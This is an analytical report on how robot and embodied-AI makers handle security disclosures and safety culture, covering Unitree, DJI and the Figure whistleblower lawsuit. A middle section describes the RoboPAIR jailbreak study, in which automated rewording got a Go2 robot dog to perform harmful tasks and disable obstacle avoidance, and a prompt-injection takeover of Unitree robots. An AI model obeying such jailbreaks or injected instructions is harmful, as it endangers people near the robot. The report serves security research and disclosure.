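Companies can miss a good security report when they receive too many bad ones. Apple received so many AI-written reports that a serious macOS flaw worth $200,000 got lost among them, according to *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026). If Apple and Google can't keep up, a robot company with two security engineers has little chance. However, none of these examples involves a robot, drone or toy maker, and no such maker has published how many reports it receives or how many are worthless. Most of the recorded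 cases of makers going silent, including Spiral Toys in 2016 and Wyze in 2019, also happened before AI-written reports became common, so those reports can't excuse them.

AI also helps people find real flaws, as Sammy Azdoufal did with DJI's Romo, so refusing every AI-assisted report would be a mistake. Google instead asks for reports with concrete proof, a workable demonstration and ideally a suggested fix, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, which adds that AI helps Google's own teams explain and repair flaws faster. Smaller makers could ask for the same kind of reports. Unitree's staff reproduced two Go2 flaws within three weeks of the researchers' first email, after receiving full technical details and a video.

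Some people who report flaws also give makers too little time. The group Austin Hackers Anonymous published its Go1 findings a day before it emailed Unitree, and Andreas Makris later stopped warning the company. A small team that must build firmware for several models can't have a fix ready without advance notice, and many such teams would struggle with the 30 days that Project Zero plans for 2028.

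But most of the researchers whose full timelines are public waited much longer than they had to. The researcher who found the Shark flaw published after 134 days, Payatu after 312 and Bitdefender after 1,119.

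## What does the record predict about the safety culture of embodied AI firms?

Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts through a physical machine, such as a humanoid, a robot dog or a home robot. The firms that build it have a short history with security researchers, and most of what is public concerns one company, Unitree. That history is a fair guide to how such a firm will handle the next reported software flaw, but a poor guide to whether it measures how hard its robot can hit a person, or how it treats an employee who warns that the force is too high.

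### What safety culture means

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident but did not define it. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). An organisation has a safety culture when its character and its people's attitudes make safety the overriding priority, so that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

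That definition applied only to nuclear plants. The IAEA's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, no longer mentions them, and other industries have borrowed the idea without agreeing on what it means. There is still no universal definition, according to *What is safety culture?*, a page from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, which lists "the way we do things around here" as one version.

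The 1991 report is still useful because it describes visible signs of an organisation's attitude to safety that an outsider can check. The advisers chose this approach because nobody can see an attitude, and they expected every organisation to insist that it already behaved well. They also warned that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically. For example, a company might acknowledge every security report within three days and then leave it in a queue.

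Some signs of safety culture appear in how a company handles security reports. The IAEA looked for managers who are open about safety and invite outsiders to examine their work. It wanted staff to act on findings promptly, and it used the number of pending repair jobs as an indicator. A researcher might count unpatched flaws in the same way. After an incident, the IAEA expected a thorough review and a strong correction, which for a robot maker would include searching the rest of its code for the same mistake.

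The record also partly shows how candid these firms are. The IAEA wanted staff to report their own errors, and it warned managers against punishing people in ways that encourage concealment. By that standard, DJI was wrong to dismiss the developers who leaked its keys in 2017. But the IAEA accepted discipline for gross negligence, and DJI could argue that leaking keys to customers' passport images qualified.

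Other signs are hidden from outsiders. A disclosure timeline doesn't show whether managers postpone a launch after a bad test, whether staff record near misses, or whether anyone has measured the force of a robot's arm. It also gives little information about how the robot's AI model responds to a dangerous order. The IAEA expected people to learn such things by inspecting the plant and talking to its staff, and it offered its list of questions mainly so that organisations could examine themselves.

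### Does good conduct in one area go with good conduct in another?

It is reasonable to expect a link between how a firm handles security reports and its safety culture, because the same executives decide how many engineers read those reports and how many test the robot's joints. A chief executive in a hurry may neglect both. The IAEA argued that safety culture "flows down from actions by the senior management", but presented this as the shared judgement of its nuclear experts rather than as a measured result.

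There is little evidence from consumer devices that a maker's disclosure policy predicts how physically safe its products are. Copper Horse and Consumer Reports surveyed which makers had disclosure policies, but neither compared those policies with injuries, recalls or physical tests. The argument for a link therefore rests mostly on plausibility.

DJI's history counts against assuming that a company that responds poorly to security reports will also neglect physical safety. In 2020 DJI defended its drones' flight limits on safety grounds while playing down researchers' findings about its apps. A company can take physical safety seriously, especially when a regulator is watching, and still resent outsiders who point out security flaws.

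### What three makers offer researchers

This comparison covers three makers of legged robots and their terms for researchers or dealings with them. The entries for AgiBot and Boston Dynamics come from the companies' own pages, and those for Unitree come mainly from researchers who reported flaws to it.

| | AgiBot | Boston Dynamics | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the evidence | September 2026 | Undated page | May 2025 to September 2026 |
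| Security contact | Yes | Yes | Mailbox since May 2025, reporting programme since November 2025 |
| Disclosure policy | Yes, with a 90-day target where feasible | Yes, with no deadline | Has a programme; terms unclear |
| Safe harbour | Yes, for good-faith research within its rules | None on its reporting page | Unknown |
| Bounty | Unclear | No | Yes, $5,000 to one researcher in August 2026 |
| Advisories | Promised with each fix | Unknown | None naming the versions that fix UniPwn |

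The table isn't enough to rank the firms, because AgiBot has the best terms but no track record, and Unitree has the worst history but now pays researchers.

None of the 23 cases compared earlier involves Figure, Tesla, Agility Robotics or 1X, which makes the home robot Neo, though they are among the best-known humanoid makers. Their absence is not evidence of good or bad conduct. They may have security contacts and may have repaired flaws privately, and a company can keep its reporting terms on a bounty platform or in a customer contract, where a search of its website would miss them. Researchers may also have had no robots to test, since none of these companies has sold machines to hobbyists on the scale that Unitree has.

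### The lawsuit against Figure

The best-documented allegations about internal safety practices at a humanoid robot maker came from an employee. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure, sued the company in federal court in northern California on 21 November 2025. Investors had valued Figure, which is based in California, at $39 billion that September. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), Gruendel claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

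Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes the complaint, in which Gruendel says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, incident reporting system or process for assessing the robots' risks. The only other person responsible for workers' safety was an outside contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. The chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved his safety plan at first but told him they disliked written product requirements.

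In early 2025, by Gruendel's account, Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in homes. Gruendel wrote a plan and called a meeting, which Adcock skipped. Investors saw and liked a fairly complete safety plan, which the company then weakened. Gruendel says he warned his managers that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

In July Gruendel tested how hard the robot could hit and calculated that it produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also describes a robot that malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. Gruendel pressed for an emergency stop button. He says the company cooperated at first but then more or less dropped the work, and that it removed a safety feature because somebody disliked how it looked. Figure dismissed him in September.

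Figure's spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and that his claims were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. The lawsuit gives a different reason for the dismissal, a change in business direction, according to *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025). *Leader spotlight* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that no trial had tested any of the claims as of early December 2026.

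Much of the complaint should be easy to check, because it refers to test results, messages to the chief executive and a written plan that investors had seen. According to the complaint, Figure also gave Gruendel a raise of $10,000 a year the day after the impact tests, with a note praising his "continued growth and impact". If that note exists, it is hard to reconcile with poor performance two months later, though he could have fallen out with managers in between. Both Gruendel and Figure have an interest in how the story sounds.

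A verdict would not necessarily settle whether Figure's robots were dangerous. The law firm DDG explains that one of the California laws in the case presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, unless the employer can show otherwise. Another protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Gruendel could therefore win without proving that the robots were dangerous, and Figure could win even if they were, if it had a genuine reason to dismiss him.

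If the allegations are true, Figure was failing on signs of safety culture that outsiders can't see. The IAEA wanted staff to report even errors that had no apparent consequences, and managers to put safety before production when the two conflicted. A researcher who reported a software flaw to Figure in the same months could have received a quick, friendly reply without learning about the refrigerator incident.

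The complaint mostly concerns the Figure 02 robot. Figure unveiled its successor, Figure 03, in October 2025, after Gruendel had left, so his measurements may not apply to the current machine. Adcock has since said that Figure will sell robots to consumers only once it has proved them safe and reliable, and that it will probably lease them, which would make a dangerous machine easier to take back. He says Figure keeps "well over a thousand" robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff, so its own employees currently face the most risk if he is wrong about the robots' safety.

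### RoboPAIR and the makers' replies

Some robots use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn spoken or typed requests into movement. Such a robot can also do harm when its motors work properly and nobody has broken into its software, because someone can word a request so that the model does something its developers trained it to refuse. This is called a jailbreak, and *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily it could happen.

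Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania built RoboPAIR, a program that automatically rewords a harmful request until the model complies. It also checks that the robot could carry out the result. They tried it on Unitree's Go2 robot dog, on the Jackal, a wheeled research vehicle from Clearpath Robotics, and on Dolphins, a self-driving model from Nvidia.

The researchers made five attempts at each of seven harmful tasks on the Go2, including colliding with a person and spying on people. When they asked outright, the dog obeyed in three of the 35 attempts. With RoboPAIR's wording it obeyed in all 35. An older program designed for chatbots worked in 17, and a much simpler rewording that needed no program worked in 34. That last result is the most worrying, because an attacker needed almost no skill to get it. The researchers could also get the dog to switch off its own obstacle avoidance.

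In these tests, an attacker needed physical access to the Go2 or the Jackal, and the researchers thought neither robot could reason well enough to do serious harm without precise instructions. The Go2 apparently ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Newer models may refuse more of these requests, but a robot that understands its surroundings better could also do more damage when its model complies.

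The makers appear to have responded well. Before publication, the researchers sent their findings and a draft of the paper to Nvidia, Clearpath, Unitree and leading AI companies, and they later thanked the three robot companies for "thoughtful dialogue". Wojcik (2024), in *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*, wrote that the university was working with the companies to improve how they test their AI. This is the university's own announcement, and it describes continuing work rather than a finished repair. The dates of the first message and the first replies are not public.

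Unitree's part in this is surprising because it ignored or stopped answering other researchers in 2022 and 2025. Perhaps the Pennsylvania researchers reached somebody who understood their work, or perhaps a draft paper from a well-known robotics laboratory looked more like research than an accusation. Either way, Unitree treated outsiders inconsistently, so anybody judging its culture from a single episode would have been misled.

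Later reports covered both ordinary software flaws and the behaviour of AI models. In their December 2025 conference talk, Qu, Xu and Xiao described the cloud flaw and a way to take over Unitree robots through their AI agent. According to the summary published by CCC, the hackers' association that runs the conference, they used prompt injection (slipping instructions into what an AI model reads or hears) and gained full control of the robot's computer. Makers' replies have varied. Unitree paid Olivier Laflamme for the flaw in the G1's chatbot service, while Energize Lab would not discuss its Eiliko robot.

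### Why a jailbreak is hard to report as a bug

The usual disclosure process assumes that a flaw lets someone do something the product's owner did not permit. But the person who jailbreaks a robot may be its owner, and the victim may be someone else in the room. A security team that receives a report of such a jailbreak could reasonably reply that it involved no unauthorized access.

It is also hard to say what counts as harmful behavior in a robot. A chatbot's bomb-making instructions are harmful anywhere, but a robot walking forward is harmful only if a person is in the way. Robey and colleagues conclude that filters designed for chatbots may not work on robots, because the same command can be safe in one room and dangerous in the next. An engineer who tries to reproduce the problem on an empty laboratory floor may see a robot behaving normally.

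Jailbreaks are harder to describe in an advisory than most software bugs, which usually either work or don't on a given version, because a jailbreak succeeds only some of the time. The Go2 obeyed one set of harmful requests in 31 of 35 attempts and another in 34. A maker that cut the figure to five would have improved its product but couldn't call the flaw fixed, and an attacker could then look for different wording. The version affected can also be uncertain. The Pennsylvania researchers had to infer which OpenAI model the Go2 used, partly by asking the robot, and then tested a newer one in case they were wrong. A maker can also change how every robot behaves by switching models on a server, without releasing any firmware.

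Responsibility is also split, because many robot companies rent their language model from an AI company. The robot maker can't retrain the model, and the AI company may see little reason to retrain it for one customer's robot. A researcher who reports a flaw to either company could be referred to the other. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could step in, but one of the companies would still have to accept responsibility for the problem.

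Part of the problem fits the existing process. In the attack that Qu and his colleagues described, the attacker first fooled the AI agent, whose output could then run commands on the robot's computer with full privileges. The second step relies on a conventional software flaw that a firmware update can fix. A report that separates the two steps gives the maker's engineers something definite to repair.

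Robey and colleagues recommend physical safety filters, which set hard limits on a robot's actions based on its surroundings. Such a filter might cap the speed of an arm near a person, regardless of the language model's output. Gruendel says he was doing this kind of product safety work at Figure. The filters protect people equally from a jailbreak, a hacked robot and a plain malfunction, but they also make the robot less capable, since a slower arm does less. How a company balances safety against capability would be the best single piece of evidence about its safety culture, but a record of security reports doesn't show it.

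### Why past conduct may be a bad guide

This record covers very few companies, and only Unitree's cases involve humanoids. A forecast about humanoid makers such as Figure or Tesla would therefore assume that they will behave like vacuum, drone and toy makers and one Chinese robot company, despite having different products, owners and staff. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree had ignored researchers' reports "as other manufacturers do". He evidently thinks the habit is general, but his company has a commercial interest in that view.

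The customers differ too. Figure's previous robot worked in a trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Unlike the owner of a vacuum, BMW can write repair deadlines into a contract, send its own security testers and return the robots. Professional buyers don't always use that power. Andreas Makris says the Nottinghamshire police ignored his warning about their Unitree robot dog.

Humanoid makers may also have far more money than the companies in the record. Figure announced in September 2025 that it had raised more than $1 billion, and a year later it agreed a deal for computing power worth an initial $3.5 billion. A firm with Figure's funds can hire as many people as it needs to read security reports, but SharkNinja had money too, so funding doesn't guarantee that a firm will hire them.

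Almost every case in the record began before the EU's reporting duty took effect in September 2026, and all of them predate its repair duty, which starts in December 2027. AI has also made flaws quicker to find, and probably quicker to fix. A median repair time from 2016 to 2026 could therefore be out of date before many homes have a humanoid robot.

Companies can also change quickly. In late September 2025, days after UniPwn became public, a forecaster would have had good reason to predict that Unitree would keep ignoring researchers, but within six weeks the company answered Laflamme's message about the Go2. Paganini notes that Laflamme also gave Unitree credit for its later response on the G1.

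These objections rule out any ranking of firms by safety culture. Such a ranking could also never be proved wrong, because nobody agrees on how to measure safety culture. Narrower forecasts about events that outsiders can observe are still possible.

### Four predictions

The best-supported prediction is that most firmware flaws researchers report in humanoids before the end of 2028 will take longer than 90 days to fix. In earlier cases, repairs to an app or a device took a median of about 145 days, and Unitree needed 118 days to fix the Go2 even while cooperating fully. A humanoid's firmware also controls a heavy body, which is a good reason to test updates slowly. Repairs could get faster, though, because disclosure deadlines are falling towards 30 days, European law will soon require prompt repairs, and a company that leases its robots or keeps them on its own site can update them all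 itself. A median below 90 days across ten or more dated cases from at least four makers would refute the prediction.

Makers that learn to treat researchers well will still ship the same kinds of mistake for at least two more years. DJI and Unitree have both done so already. Bondu is the main counterexample, because its engineers immediately searched for similar flaws, and AI tools now make that search much easier. Independent audits of new models in 2027 and 2028, covering several makers with earlier flaws on record, could test the prediction. It would be wrong if most of the auditors found no repeat of a published flaw. Ordinary research can't test it, because people seldom report finding nothing.

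Makers will discuss reports about the behaviour of a robot's AI model but document very few repairs. That is what happened after RoboPAIR, and makers have no agreed way to say that a jailbreak is fixed. Companies do have reasons to do better. A video of a humanoid attacking someone on request would be very bad for sales, and a maker can describe, date and test a physical limit on force. The prediction fails if, by the end of 2028, three leading makers have each published a notice that describes a reported jailbreak, names the affected robots, and gives the attack's success rate before and after the change.

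The last prediction is that firms which dismiss security researchers are more likely than other firms to have dismissed their own safety staff. It bears most directly on safety culture and is the least certain. The IAEA's reasoning supports it, since both groups bring bad news to the same executives. So does the pressure to launch, which makes any warning unwelcome. DJI's care over flight limits counts against it, and so does the fact that a company can easily hire a friendly security team without changing how its product managers work. Employees are also easier to silence than outside researchers, so evidence that the worst firms dismissed their safety staff may not emerge for years.

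Court findings, accident investigations and regulators' reports could eventually show whether the prediction is right, if enough of them appear. Someone would need to score how each of perhaps a dozen firms had treated researchers before learning how it had treated its staff. If the two scores were unrelated, the prediction would be wrong, and a company's disclosure record would be evidence only about its security team. Figure can be at most one of those dozen firms, and its case covers only the treatment of staff until a researcher publishes an account of reporting a flaw to the company.
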